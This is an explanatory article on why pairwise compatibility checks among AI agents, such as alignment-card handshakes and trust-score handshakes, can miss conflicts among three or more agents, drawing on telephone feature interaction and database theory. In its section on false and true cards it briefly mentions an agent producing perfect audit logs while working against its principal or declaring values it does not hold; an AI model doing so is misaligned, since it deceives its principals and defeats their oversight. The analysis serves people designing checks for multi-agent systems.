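# Why pairwise value compatibility checks can miss conflicts among three or more agents

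## Background: agents, telephone features and the step from pairs to groups

Pairwise compatibility checking tests whether several AI agents can work together. A person or a program compares what two agents value and refuse to do, and repeats this for every pair. This check is complete for two agents but may fall short for three or more, because a group can have a conflict that does not appear in any of its pairs. Telephone engineers encountered a closely related problem long before today's AI agents, when services that worked well alone began to disrupt each other on the same line.

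### Agents that share work

An AI agent is a system that perceives and acts on its surroundings with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach a goal. This definition roughly follows the wording of *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, from the intergovernmental policy site OECD.AI. Many current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that agents differ from plain chatbots by working in a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out (by running code or sending a message, for example), and the result goes back to the model, which plans again.

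An agent usually works for somebody, and many of the tasks people want done involve more than one owner. Buying a sofa involves a buyer, a shop, a payment firm and a carrier, and each could run its own agent. Connecting two companies' agents used to take custom code for every pairing, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*. Google announced A2A, an open standard, in April 2025 to remove that work. With A2A, an agent publishes a description of what it can do, and another company's agent reads the description and sends the first agent a task. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back the standard. Huawei's phone assistant uses it to hand long-running jobs to agents inside apps, and Google and PayPal are building on it so that shopping agents can deal with merchants' agents over products, prices and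 orders.

Firms can back a standard without using it, though. By Rijo's count, only five of 22 AI firms use A2A. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 seldom set out to make agents coordinate, and when one agent did pass a customer's query to another, it typically did so once, with little back-and-forth. Large groups of agents with different owners are therefore not yet routine, which leaves time to work out how to check them.

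Under A2A, an agent that sends a task sees only what the other agent chooses to return, not its reasoning, memory or tools. The other agent's published description covers its skills and technical details, but need not say what it will refuse or whose interests come first when interests diverge. Suppose a shopping agent has instructions to share as little personal data as possible, and a merchant's agent will not complete a sale without a date of birth. Comparing the agents' values beforehand could reveal this conflict before the order starts, rather than halfway through it. One tool for making this comparison is mnemom's *Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP)*, an open-source extension of A2A. It gives each agent an alignment card, a machine-readable statement of its values, permitted actions and forbidden actions, and a function compares two agents' cards before they start.

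The function takes two cards, so it is a pairwise check, meaning that it tests two agents at a time with no other agent present. However, the owners care about how the agents will behave in a composition, which is a set of agents that act on the same task or shared state. The term also applies to a set of telephone features. Each check includes every agent in a composition of two, but leaves out at least one when there are three or more.

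### Features that worked alone

Telephone companies began to sell add-ons in the 1960s, when computers took over the switching of calls. Engineers call each add-on a feature, meaning a unit of function added to the basic service of connecting two people. Call waiting and call forwarding are both features.

The standard example of a conflict between features involves one subscriber who has both call waiting and call forwarding on busy. Call waiting alerts a person who is already on the phone to a new call. Call forwarding on busy sends a new call to another number when the line is in use. If a new call arrives during a conversation, the exchange can't satisfy both features. If it forwards the call, the subscriber gets no chance to take it, and call waiting has failed. If it signals the waiting call, the call does not go to the other number, and forwarding has failed. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues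 (2002), in *Feature Interaction*, a review of the field, point out that the subscriber's expectations go unmet either way. Testing either feature alone would find no fault.

This is a feature interaction, a change in how one feature behaves caused by the presence of another. The term is neutral, and some interactions are desirable. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999), written at AT&T, describes a system in which engineers give every treatment of a busy line a priority, and only the highest-ranking treatment that applies takes effect. A lower-ranking treatment then does nothing, even when its own description says it should act. This fits the definition of an interaction, and the engineers intended it. Their scheme would also settle the clash between call waiting and forwarding, because they would decide in advance which feature takes priority.

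Bad interactions were common largely because of how companies built features. Different developers added them over many years and, as Calder and colleagues note, usually tested them in isolation or with one particular service. Yet all the features modified the same thing, the live connection between people. Competition made the problem harder. By 1993, the industry wanted networks to which many rival suppliers could add features quickly, and *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond* (Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues), published that year, called feature interaction a major roadblock to that plan. Researchers had started a series of international workshops on the problem in 1992.

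Agents from different vendors are in much the same position. Separate teams build and test them separately, and the agents then work on the same order or calendar. The comparison is limited because a telephone feature is a fixed program whose behaviour engineers can in principle write down in full, whereas a language model's behaviour is much harder to specify, and an alignment card records only what its author declared. But telephone researchers have spent decades studying how parts that pass their tests can fail together, and they have had to be precise about how many parts it takes to produce a failure.

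### Three agents and one delivery slot

Call waiting and call forwarding clash as a pair, so a pairwise check can find the conflict. The smallest conflict that every pairwise check can miss has three members. Suppose three agents must agree on one of three delivery slots. A customer's agent accepts slots 1 and 2, a courier's agent accepts 2 and 3, and a warehouse's agent accepts 1 and 3.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
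|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's agent | accepts | accepts | refuses |
| Courier's agent | refuses | accepts | accepts |
| Warehouse's agent | accepts | refuses | accepts |

The customer's agent and the courier's agent can agree on slot 2, the courier's and the warehouse's on slot 3, and the warehouse's and the customer's on slot 1. All three pairwise checks pass, but each slot has one agent that refuses it, so no slot works for all three. No agent has lied or changed its preferences, and repeating the checks more carefully would give the same results.

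A group like this is a minimal conflict, meaning that its members cannot all be satisfied together but every smaller group within it can. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, use the same definition and stress that "minimal" means that no member is superfluous. A minimal conflict need not be the smallest one present. If a fourth agent that will take any slot joins, the four still cannot all be satisfied, but they are not a minimal conflict because the original three conflict without the fourth. Two agents that clash directly are a minimal conflict of two, provided each could be satisfied alone. A minimal conflict with exactly three members is a three-way conflict, and by definition every pairwise check within it passes.

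Drawing lots does not resolve the conflict among the three agents. Li and Shen work through a case with the same table, in which a program that controls a chatbot must choose between asking a question, declining and helping. The program cannot tell three situations apart, and a different response is wrong in each. Whatever odds it uses, it will choose the wrong response at least a third of the time in at least one situation. For the deliveries, an even draw gives each agent an unacceptable slot a third of the time, and an uneven draw does so more often for at least one agent.

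The same pattern appears outside timetables. In *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors* (2025), three agents try to identify a mystery metal, and each has narrowed six candidates down to three. Every two agents still have a candidate in common, but no candidate is on all three lists. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gives an example about units that doesn't involve preferences. Three agents record the length of the same steel beam, one in metres, one in millimetres and one in inches. The conversion from millimetres to inches divides by 25 instead of 25.4, which looks plausible to the two agents who use it. But a length of 1 metre converted to millimetres, then to inches, then back to metres becomes 1.016 metres.

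A group can also fail because two of its agents were never compared. Suppose instead that the customer's agent accepts only slot 1, the courier's agent accepts 1 and 2, and the warehouse's agent accepts only 2. The courier's agent deals with both of the others, compares itself with each, and passes both times. The customer's agent and the warehouse's agent have no slot in common, but no one has compared them because they never deal with each other directly. They are an unchecked pair, meaning two agents that affect each other but were never compared, usually because they deal with each other only through a third. An unchecked pair may or may not be compatible.

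*Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily pairs of agents go unchecked when developers test only against a common reference. Suppose agents are points on a map, and two agents are safe together if they are at most some distance *d* apart. A regulator publishes one reference point, and every developer places an agent within *d* of it. Two of these agents can lie on opposite sides of the reference, up to 2*d* apart, so they can be unsafe together even though each passed its test against the reference.

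An unchecked pair is easy to confuse with a three-way conflict, because in both cases the group fails even though every check that anyone ran has passed. Checking the missed pair exposes a clash between its two members, but a three-way conflict can exist even when every pair passes, so finding it requires a test that includes all three members.

### Counting parties and counting rules

A conflict that involves three people may still be between only two features. Calder and colleagues' review gives a telephone example with users A, B and C, here called Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice subscribes to a screening feature that stops her line from reaching numbers on a list, and Carol's number is on the list. Bob forwards his calls to Carol when he is busy. Alice rings Bob while he is on the phone. If the call goes on to Carol, Alice's screening has failed, and if it stops, Bob's forwarding has failed.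 Carol contributes only a telephone number, so a pairwise check of screening and forwarding can find the conflict if the tester includes a third telephone.

*Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* (Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2013) retells a similar case from e-mail. One computer sends an encrypted message to a second, which automatically forwards it to a third. The second computer lacks the third one's encryption key, so it forwards the message in plain text. This case also involves three machines but only two features, encryption and forwarding. Apel and colleagues classify interactions by the smallest set of features that triggers them, however many people or machines are involved. This is safer than counting people or machines, which would wrongly make both cases look like evidence that pairwise checks fail.

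A three-way conflict among rules can also occur when there are only two agents. Suppose the customer's agent has two rules, one allowing slots 1 and 2 and the other allowing slots 2 and 3, while the warehouse's agent has a single rule allowing slots 1 and 3. Any two of these rules share a slot, but all three share none. Checking the rules two at a time therefore misses the conflict. Comparing the two agents finds it if the check first combines the customer's rules, because the customer's agent can accept only slot 2, which the warehouse's agent doesn't allow. Whether a pairwise check is enough thus depends partly on whether it compares agents or individual rules.

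### What a full set of passes leaves open

In the delivery example, if the customer's agent and the courier's agent have no slot in common, adding a third agent cannot create one. Li and colleagues prove more generally that, under their definition of compatibility, every subset of a compatible set is also compatible, so a single incompatible pair is enough to reject the group.

Passed checks are harder to interpret than failed ones. The delivery slots show that every pair can pass even when no slot suits the whole group, but this is only one example, and it depends on a warehouse that accepts the first and last slots but refuses the one in between. In other settings, passed checks sometimes do guarantee that the whole group is compatible. *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN* (Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues, 2026) studies software agents that share control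 of a mobile network's radio settings. Each agent tolerates one unbroken range of values on every measurement it watches, so if every pair passes, there is one set of readings that would suit all the agents.

It matters when pairwise checks are enough, because checking every pair takes far fewer checks than checking every group. A set of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, but 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 groups of two or more. For ten agents, that is 45 pairs and 1,013 groups. If all 45 pairs pass, it is still unclear what we can infer about the other 968 groups, which have three or more agents each.

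## How a pairwise value check works and what it certifies

We need to know what one passed check establishes about two agents before we can say what a set of passed checks implies about a group. The Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP) is a good example because its comparison, called the value coherence handshake, is simple. In *Trust Protocols for Anthropic/OpenAI/Gemini*, alexgarden (2026) describes building the protocol while running long-lived teams of agents that rules alone could not keep in line. In one example from that post, an agent that values moving fast meets one that values rollback safety, the ability to undo a change that goes wrong. The comparison gives the pair a low score, which reveals the conflict before work starts.

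### What a card contains

The sample card that mnemom publishes is for a shopping agent. It starts with the agent's identifier and a note about its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Here, the principal is a human who has delegated authority to the agent.

The shopping agent's values come next, in two lists. In the first, it declares that it values its principal's benefit, transparency and minimal use of data. The second, "conflicts_with", contains values it will not accept in a partner, here deceptive marketing and hidden fees. These are short labels without definitions, so two developers could write "transparency" and mean different things. The second list also depends on the partner's honesty, since a merchant that charges hidden fees has little reason to declare them on its card.

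The card then sets out what the agent may and may not do. The agent can search, compare and recommend without asking anyone, but it must never share credentials or subscribe to services. The card also lists escalation triggers, which are conditions under which the agent must stop and refer the decision to its principal. The sample has one trigger, for any purchase above 100, with the stated reason that such a purchase exceeds the agent's own spending limit. The card also commits the agent to keeping a log of its decisions for 90 days and answering queries about it.

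### What happens when two agents compare cards

The comparison function takes the two agents' cards and a description of the task, so the same two agents can presumably pass for one job and fail for another. It returns a verdict (compatible or not), a numerical score, a breakdown of how the values line up and a list of any conflicts. mnemom's developer guide does not give the formula for the score, but the inputs alone show what the function can miss.

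If the verdict is negative, the program that called the function decides what to do. The options suggested in the sample code are referring the conflict to the principals and negotiating the scope of the task. For example, if a merchant's agent asks for a date of birth that the shopping agent will not give, the principals could settle the matter, or the agents could limit the order to goods that need no age check.

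In a larger group, narrowing the scope for one pair can invalidate an earlier pass for another. In the delivery example, suppose the customer's and courier's agents settle on slot 2, the only one they share, and the customer's agent changes its card to match. Its earlier pass with the warehouse's agent depended on slot 1, so a new comparison between those two fails. Repeating the checks after every agreement would expose this three-way conflict, although it would look like a disagreement between two agents.

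Repeated checks can also raise false alarms. If the customer's and courier's agents both accept slots 1 and 2, and the warehouse's agent accepts only slot 1, then slot 1 suits all three. But if the first two agents have already settled on slot 2, the comparison with the warehouse's agent fails.

### Three true cards and one budget

Suppose an office uses three agents to prepare for an event. One orders food, one orders printing and one orders flowers. Their cards differ only in their identifiers. All three list the same values, the same permitted and forbidden actions, and the same instruction to ask before any purchase above $100. Each agent plans one $90 purchase, and the event has a budget of $200.

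All three pairs should pass. In each comparison the function receives two cards with the same contents, so it could reject a pair only if it would also reject an agent paired with its own copy. If the score depends only on the contents of the cards and the task, every pair gets the same score, whatever the formula. But this is a three-way conflict, because the budget covers any two of the purchases, at $180, but not all three, at $270.

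No card mentions the budget, but adding it to the task description would not help. Even if the function could read the budget and add up the planned purchases, each of the three pairs would total $180 and pass. Pairwise checks miss the overspend whenever the budget is at least twice the price of one purchase but less than three times that price.

In larger groups, checking three agents at a time may not be enough either. If ten agents each plan to spend $90 from a shared budget of $500, any five would spend $450, which is within the budget, but six would spend $540. The smallest conflict has six members, so checking every group of up to five agents would not find it.

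The office could work around the problem by splitting the budget. If each card required the agent to ask before spending more than $66, three purchases could not exceed $198 without somebody's approval. A card can express that rule, and if the cards are true, the total stays within the budget. The agents would lose some flexibility, because one would have to ask about its $90 order even when the other two were buying nothing. Whoever writes the cards must also know how many agents will share the budget, which is harder when the agents have different owners.

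AAP's later checks would not catch the overspend either. After an agent has acted, the protocol can compare the agent's log with its card to see whether it stayed within its permitted actions, asked when it had to and applied the values it declared. Each log would contain one permitted purchase below the $100 limit, so all three agents could pass even though the event was $70 over budget.

### Values that clash only in combination

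A three-way conflict can arise from the agents' values as well as from a limited budget. Suppose an insurer has an auditing agent that must be able to review every decision on a claim. It can watch decisions as they happen, if they come slowly enough, or read the working notes afterwards. A second agent values speed and settles hundreds of claims a minute. A third values minimal data and deletes the working notes as soon as a claim closes.

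| Agents at work | Pace and records | Can the auditing agent do its job? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing and speed | Fast, with records | Yes, by reading the records |
| Auditing and minimal data | Slow, without records | Yes, by watching |
| Speed and minimal data | Fast, without records | It is not involved |
| All three | Fast, without records | No |

The auditing agent objects only to speed combined with minimal data, but the "conflicts_with" list on the sample card holds single values, so the agent's developer has no good way to fill it in. Listing speed would rule out the second agent even when full records exist. Listing minimal data would rule out the third agent even when the work is slow enough to watch. If the developer lists neither, the auditing agent's card would not show the conflict.

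A new version of the card could allow entries for combinations of values. The comparison would still miss this conflict because it covers only one other card at a time, and the two values are on different cards. An entry for the combination would take effect only if a single agent declared both values.

### False cards and true cards

mnemom is frank about what its protocol cannot do, and describes AAP as "a transparency protocol, not a trust protocol". The handshake compares declared values, without verifying that the agents hold those values or will act on them. Passing the later audit does not make an agent safe either, because an agent can match its card perfectly when the card itself is bad. The logs record selected decision points, so important reasoning may happen between entries. An agent could even produce perfect logs while working against its principal.

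Most of these warnings are about agents that don't behave as their cards declare. Better monitoring and penalties for false declarations could reduce that mismatch. Neither would prevent the conflicts in the office and insurer examples, where every card is true and every agent does only what its card permits.

Gradient Institute (2025), an Australian research organisation, makes the broader point that agents built on language models may not be safe together even if each is safe alone. That problem can arise with only two agents, whereas the office's conflict needs three.

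Someone investigating a failure needs to know whether the cards were true. If an agent's card was false, the remedy is to correct the card or exclude the agent. If all the cards were true, removing any one of the office's three agents would end the conflict, but the removed agent would not be faulty.

### Checks for whole groups

The protocol changed quickly after its release. PyPI (2026), the public index of Python software, lists twelve versions between 1 and 27 February 2026, from 0.1.0 to 0.5.0. The guide accompanying version 0.6.2 of the TypeScript edition still describes only a comparison of two cards. However, that guide gives the current version as 0.1.1, so mnemom may have added a group check without updating the guide.

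Mnemom also publishes a software kit for its commercial platform, and it lists a planned function called "org.coherence" in the kit's notes. The name suggests a check across an organisation, but Mnemom does not explain in the notes what the function computes. The kit also gives developers a catalogue of values, which should make them less likely to use the same label to mean different things.

The kit also builds each agent's card from several layers, including one for the organisation and one for the team, which could help with shared budgets. A company that knows it has three buying agents could use a shared layer to give all of them the $66 limit, but it couldn't do this for agents that belong to other companies.

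Whether a group check can detect conflicts that pairwise checks miss depends on what information it uses. An obvious design compares every pair and reports the average or lowest score. In a live demonstration, alexgarden shows four agents handling a software failure. Checking them this way would take six comparisons. But the agents also form five larger groups (four groups of three, and the full group), and a summary of the pair scores contains no new information about those groups.

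No formula that uses only the pairwise results can fix this. In the office example, the three purchases fit a $300 budget but not a $200 one. With either budget, every pair totals $180 and passes. A formula given only those results must return the same answer for both budgets, so it will be wrong about one of them.

A useful group check therefore needs more information than the pairwise results. For the delivery slots, reading all three cards together and looking for a slot that appears on every one would be enough, provided each card listed the slots its agent accepts. For the office, the check would also need the budget and the planned purchases, which aren't on the cards.

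### A handshake that tests trust instead of values

Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft specification for systems of many agents, describes a handshake that tests an agent's identity and record but doesn't compare values. One agent sends a random challenge, and the other signs it with a private cryptographic key. The first agent then runs eight checks in order. The first six establish that the reply answers the right challenge, arrived in time and came from the expected agent, which must be active in a central registry and hold the right key. The last two test whether the agent's trust score is high enough and whether it has the capabilities required for the job.

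The trust score runs from 0 to 1,000 and combines five ratings. Policy compliance and security each count for 25%, output quality for 20%, and resource efficiency and behaviour towards other agents for 15% each. A new agent starts at 500 and the default pass mark is 700, so new agents fail until their scores improve or somebody lowers the mark. The score must come from the registry, not from the agent itself. AgentMesh is stricter here than AAP, whose handshake relies on what each agent declares.

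A good score is still weak evidence that an agent will work well with others. If each rating also runs from 0 to 1,000, an agent rated zero for its behaviour towards other agents and 1,000 for everything else would score 850 and pass comfortably.

A pass in AgentMesh certifies that an agent controls a registered identity, has a sufficient score and holds the required capabilities. These are all facts about one agent, and adding a third agent does not change them. Checking every pair is therefore enough to show that every agent in the group meets the handshake's requirements, but not that the agents are compatible. All three delivery agents could score 900 and have permission to book deliveries, and there would still be no slot that suits them all.

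The AgentMesh handshake can also miss conflicts within a pair, because none of its eight checks covers values. The shopping agent that guards personal data and the merchant's agent that demands a date of birth could both pass. A pass in AAP instead certifies that the function found two declared sets of values compatible for a particular task. An impostor with a copied card might pass that comparison, but AgentMesh's signature check should catch the impostor. Using both handshakes would therefore catch more problems between two agents.

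Outside the handshake, Microsoft's specification limits the rate of traffic from each agent and sets a global limit for all agents combined. The global limit works because the system keeps a count that covers every agent, which no comparison of two agents can do. The office could control its budget the same way, with a single ledger that all three agents must consult before they buy anything.

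## When agreement in every pair guarantees agreement in the group

Some groups need no ledger or joint check because passing every pairwise check guarantees that they can all agree. Which groups these are depends first on what a pass means. It may mean that two agents have found one thing they could both accept, or that they accept exactly the same things. Exact agreement guarantees more, because if every pair accepts exactly the same things, the whole group does too.

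### Two meanings of a pass

Suppose a buyer's agent accepts delivery on Monday or Tuesday, and a courier's agent accepts Tuesday or Wednesday. This is a weak pass, meaning that the two agents have at least one joint option, in this case Tuesday. In a strong pass, two agents allow exactly the same values for everything they share. These agents don't have a strong pass, because only the buyer's agent allows Monday and only the courier's agent allows Wednesday. If each removed the day that the other refuses, both would allow only Tuesday and they would have a strong pass.

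When two agents share several items, a strong pass requires them to allow the same combinations of values. Suppose one agent accepts either a cheap delivery on Monday or an expensive one on Tuesday, and another accepts either price on either day. They allow the same prices and the same days, but only the second allows a cheap delivery on Tuesday, so they pass only weakly. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020) use the strong standard for database tables in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*. Two tables are consistent if deleting every column they don't share leaves them with the same rows.

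A value handshake normally tests for a weak pass by checking two cards for clashes. Two agents can have no clashes and still permit quite different things. Requiring strong passes from the start would reject many useful teams, since agents with different jobs have different limits.

Pairwise checks are enough once every agent has committed to a single value for each item it shares. Two agents are then compatible on an item only if their values are equal, so if every pair that shares the item passes, all the agents that share it have the same value. Heng traces false passes to agents comparing what they consider possible, such as plans and ranges, instead of what they have committed to. Before work starts, though, agents usually have only possibilities to compare.

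### One choice that has to suit everyone

Li and Shen's chatbot example, in which a program must ask, decline or assist, shows how weak passes can mislead. The table replaces its three situations with three agents that must share one response. A loss of 0 means the response suits the agent, and a loss of 1 means it is wrong for it.

| | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
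| Agent 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As with the delivery slots, every pair has a perfect option, but no column contains only zeros.

Drawing lots still leaves some agent with the wrong response at least a third of the time. An agent's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss it could have had, which is always 0 in the table, so regret equals loss. Agent 1 has a loss only when the group draws "decline", so its expected regret is the probability of declining. Likewise, agent 2's expected regret is the probability of assisting, and agent 3's is the probability of asking. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one must be 1/3 or more. Equal odds give each agent exactly 1/3, the lowest possible expected regret for the worst-off agent. If all three agents would accept that much regret, the conflict would disappear. At any lower tolerance it remains, even though any two agents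 can choose a response that gives neither of them any regret.

The number of options limits how large such a conflict can get. If any one agent is left out of a minimal conflict, the others all accept some option. The agent left out must refuse it, or the whole group could have used it. Each agent is therefore the only one to refuse some option, so a minimal conflict over one shared choice can't have more members than there are options. Checking pairs is enough when there are two options, and checking pairs and triples is enough when there are three. With four options, four agents that each refuse a different one can agree in every group of three but not all together. Li and Shen prove that the same limit holds when agents may draw lots.

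Heng applies the same reasoning to situations that an agent cannot tell apart. The agent can guarantee a valid action exactly when one action is valid in all of them. If there are *k* such situations and no two share a valid action, the best success rate it can guarantee is 1/*k*. In the table above, where every two rows share a valid action, the best guarantee is 2/3. Extra reasoning doesn't help, because the agent would still have to act the same way in all of the situations.

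None of this shows that such conflicts are common. Li and Shen constructed their table. When they searched for the same pattern in responses to natural-language requests, they found a candidate, but it did not hold up in repeat tests.

### A loop of rules

Three agents can also conflict when every pair has a strong pass. Let A, B and C be yes-or-no settings, such as whether each of three databases uses a new format. The first agent requires A and B to be equal, the second requires B and C to be equal, and the third requires A and C to differ.

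Any two of these rules can hold together. Setting A, B and C all to "yes" satisfies the first two agents. Setting A and B to "yes" and C to "no" satisfies the first and third, and setting only A to "yes" satisfies the second and third. But all three rules can't hold together, because the first two require A and C to be equal and the third requires them to differ.

A strong pass doesn't expose the problem. The first two agents share only B, and both allow "yes" and "no" for it. The other two pairs likewise allow both answers for the one item they share, A or C, so no agent has an answer to remove. *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (2020) gives an equivalent example with three database tables, each with two columns and two rows. Every two tables match on the column they share, but no single table could have produced all three.

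Testing larger groups of rules can still miss a conflict if the rules form a longer loop. Suppose any number of settings are arranged in a ring, and each must equal the next, except at one link where the two must differ. These rules cannot all hold together, but if any one is removed, the rest can. A ring of *k* + 1 rules therefore passes every test of *k* rules or fewer. Heng proves this with a parity puzzle, a system of rules about odd and even totals. Atserias and Kolaitis trace that type of construction to Tseitin's 1968 work on hard logic problems.

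Although small tests miss a conflict in a ring, a program can easily check for one in other ways. From "A equals B" and "B equals C", it can derive "A equals C" and compare that with the third rule. For a ring of 100 settings, it can start with "yes" at one setting, apply each rule in turn, and check whether the value is still "yes" when it returns to the start. Heng warns that deriving rules step by step works less well in some densely connected networks, where each step would have to consider more settings as the network grows.

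Heng shows that if every rule is a reversible translation, a network is consistent exactly when every loop returns its starting value. Equality, difference and unit conversion are all such translations, which is why the faulty conversion that turned 1 metre into 1.016 metres could be detected. A program can check consistency without tracing every loop. It chooses just enough links to connect all the agents, carries a value along them, and then checks each remaining link once. If ten agents have links between all 45 pairs, 9 links carry the value and the other 36 need a check. Repair is harder because finding the fewest rules to change is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast method.

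### A shared total

A shared total, like the office budget, can also cause a conflict in a group even when every pair passes in the strong sense. Suppose three agents share a limit of 20 test runs and each plans 8. Any two would use 16, but all three would use 24. Each agent controls only its own runs, and none has the limit among its own rules, so any two agents have no shared items to disagree about and pass even in the strong sense.

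Testing triples would catch this case but miss others, such as the ten agents with the $500 budget. For each test size in the table, the total exceeds the limit only when all the agents are counted.

| Largest group tested | Agents | Runs each | Runs in the largest tested group | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
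| 10 | 11 | 2 | 20 | 22 |

Whatever the largest group size *k* that a tester tries, some larger group can pass every test and still exceed the limit. Suppose *k* + 1 agents each plan to use 20/*k* of a divisible resource, such as money, and the limit is 20. Any *k* of them stay within the limit by using exactly 20, but all *k* + 1 together use 20 + 20/*k*.

Checking groups up to a fixed size can be enough if every agent uses at least some minimum amount. If every agent plans at least 5 runs, a minimal conflict has at most five members. A conflict among six would not be minimal, because any five of them would already use at least 25 runs, which is over the limit.

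Heng proves a related result about agents that check only their own spending. If two agents share a budget of 10, each may think it safe to spend 6, and together they spend 12. A pairwise check that adds the two amounts would catch this, so the result shows that agents need some joint check but doesn't show that pairwise checks are insufficient. Heng recommends a single ledger or a split budget, either of which would also work for the office. Showing agents the running total is a weaker remedy, and most teams that saw it in Heng's experiments still overspent.

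### Overlaps that form a tree

Strong passes would have exposed the conflict over asking, declining and assisting, because the agents' lists differ. They would have missed the loop and the shared total. Decades ago, database researchers worked out the conditions under which strong passes are enough.

In *On the Desirability of Acyclic Database Schemes* (1983), Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis studied when several data tables could all be parts of one large table. They showed that strong agreement between every two tables guarantees that such a large table exists, whatever the tables contain, exactly when the tables' columns overlap in a pattern called acyclic. The result applies to agents if each table is read as an agent, each column as an item the agent deals with, and each row as a combination of values the agent accepts.

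A pattern is acyclic if it has a join tree. This is a tree whose points are the agents, arranged so that the agents dealing with any one item form a single connected part. For example, if a planner and a coder share a file format, and the coder and a tester share a software version, the chain from planner to coder to tester is a join tree. The loop of rules has no join tree, because the two agents that share each setting would have to be neighbours, and the three links would make a triangle, which is not a tree.

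The guarantee follows from a simple construction:

1. Start with any agent in the tree and choose a combination that it accepts.
2. Move to a neighbour. Because the two have a strong pass, the neighbour accepts some combination with the same values for everything they share.
3. Repeat until every agent has a combination.

No new agent can clash with one visited earlier. The agents dealing with any given item form a connected part of the tree, so if the new agent shares an item with an earlier one, the neighbour just before the new agent deals with it too. The new agent has already matched that neighbour. Once every agent has a combination, the whole group agrees. The only other requirement is that each agent accepts at least one combination.

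Without a join tree, agreement in every pair no longer guarantees agreement in the group, but the group may still agree. If the third agent in the loop had required A and C to be equal, all three agents' requirements would have been compatible. The theorem shows only that some conflicts with that pattern of overlaps would pass every pairwise check.

Weak passes in every pair do not guarantee agreement in the group, even on a tree. The three delivery agents share only one item, the slot, so any tree that connects them is a join tree. Each pair has a slot that works for both agents, but no slot works for all three.

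The planner, coder and tester can fail in the same way. Suppose the planner accepts only the JSON file format, and the tester accepts only version 3 of the software. The coder accepts JSON with version 2, or CSV with version 3. The planner and coder can agree on JSON, the coder and tester can agree on version 3, and the planner and tester have no shared setting to disagree about. All the checks pass weakly, but the coder accepts JSON only with version 2, which the tester refuses. Step 2 of the construction above fails because a neighbour that accepts *some* shared value may not accept the value already chosen.

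Trying to turn the weak passes into strong ones reveals the conflict. The planner refuses CSV, so the coder drops its CSV combination. That leaves the coder with only JSON and version 2, and so with no version in common with the tester.

This procedure also avoids the false alarms that two agents can cause by settling on one option too early. An agent strikes out a combination only if a neighbour has nothing to match it, so it never removes one that the whole group could have used. On a join tree with *n* agents, the group can find out whether an agreement exists by making *n* − 1 comparisons, working inwards from the ends towards one agent. Another *n* − 1 comparisons back outwards give all the neighbours strong passes. For ten agents that makes 18 comparisons, fewer than the 45 needed to check every pair.

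The idea of an acyclic pattern is hard to grasp at first, as *Gamma Acyclicity, Annotated Relations, and Consistency Witness Functions* (2025) acknowledges, but a mechanical test can check for it. The test crosses out any item that only one agent deals with, and any agent whose remaining items all belong to one other agent, until nothing more can be crossed out. If only one agent is left, with no items, the pattern has a join tree. In the loop, every setting belongs to two agents and no agent's settings all belong to one other agent, so the test cannot cross anything out.

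A version of the result also holds for probability distributions. Vorob'ev proved it in 1962, apparently without the database researchers knowing of his work, as Atserias and Kolaitis point out. They extend both results to a broad class of tables that attach a number to each row, such as a count or a probability. For agents that behave randomly, a strong pass would mean that both agents give the shared values the same probabilities.

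### What an orchestrator has to keep

Many teams of agents have an orchestrator, a central agent that hands out work and collects the results. Heng explains why this arrangement often works. If every worker deals only with the orchestrator, and the orchestrator holds everything the workers share, the overlaps form a star, which is a kind of tree, so local checks are enough.

Checks between an orchestrator and each worker are enough only if the orchestrator does more than look for one option that it and the worker both accept. Suppose the orchestrator will take any of three delivery slots, but the customer's agent accepts only slot 1, the courier's only slot 2 and the warehouse's only slot 3. Every check passes, even though the workers have no slot in common.

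The orchestrator would find the conflict if it kept a single list of slots and removed the ones each agent rejected. The list starts with slots 1, 2 and 3. Slots 1 and 2 remain after the customer's agent, only slot 2 remains after the courier's, and none remain after the warehouse's.

When agents share several items, the list has to contain combinations of values. If an orchestrator keeps a separate list of possible values for each of the three settings from the loop, every worker leaves "yes" and "no" on every list, so the orchestrator can't detect the conflict. If it lists whole combinations instead, it starts with eight. Requiring A and B to be equal leaves four, and also requiring B and C to be equal leaves two, all "yes" and all "no". Requiring A and C to differ then leaves none.

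For a shared total, the orchestrator must also have the limit. It can then subtract 8 runs for the first worker and 8 for the second, and find that the remaining 4 are too few for the third. A lead agent that receives only summaries therefore cannot make this check. In Heng's framework, it is one more participant with a partial view.

Keeping every combination can take a lot of memory, since just twenty yes-or-no settings have 1,048,576 combinations. Heng notes that the computation needed for an exact check grows exponentially with how many items it must consider together, not with the number of agents. Checking a hundred agents in a pipeline can take little computation if each shares one item with the next, while checking five agents that share almost everything can take a lot. An orchestrator simplifies the team's structure, but it may have to store all the combinations that the workers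 no longer handle among themselves.

### Ranges and regions

Weak passes are sometimes enough on their own, without a join tree. It depends on the shape of what each agent accepts.

If each agent accepts one unbroken range on the same scale and every pair of ranges overlaps, at least one value suits the whole group. For example, three agents that must agree on a price might accept $40 to $70, $55 to $90 and $60 to $100. Every pair overlaps, and all three accept $60 to $70. This works for any number of agents because any value accepted by both the agent with the highest minimum and the agent with the lowest maximum, who may be the same agent, must fall within everyone's range.

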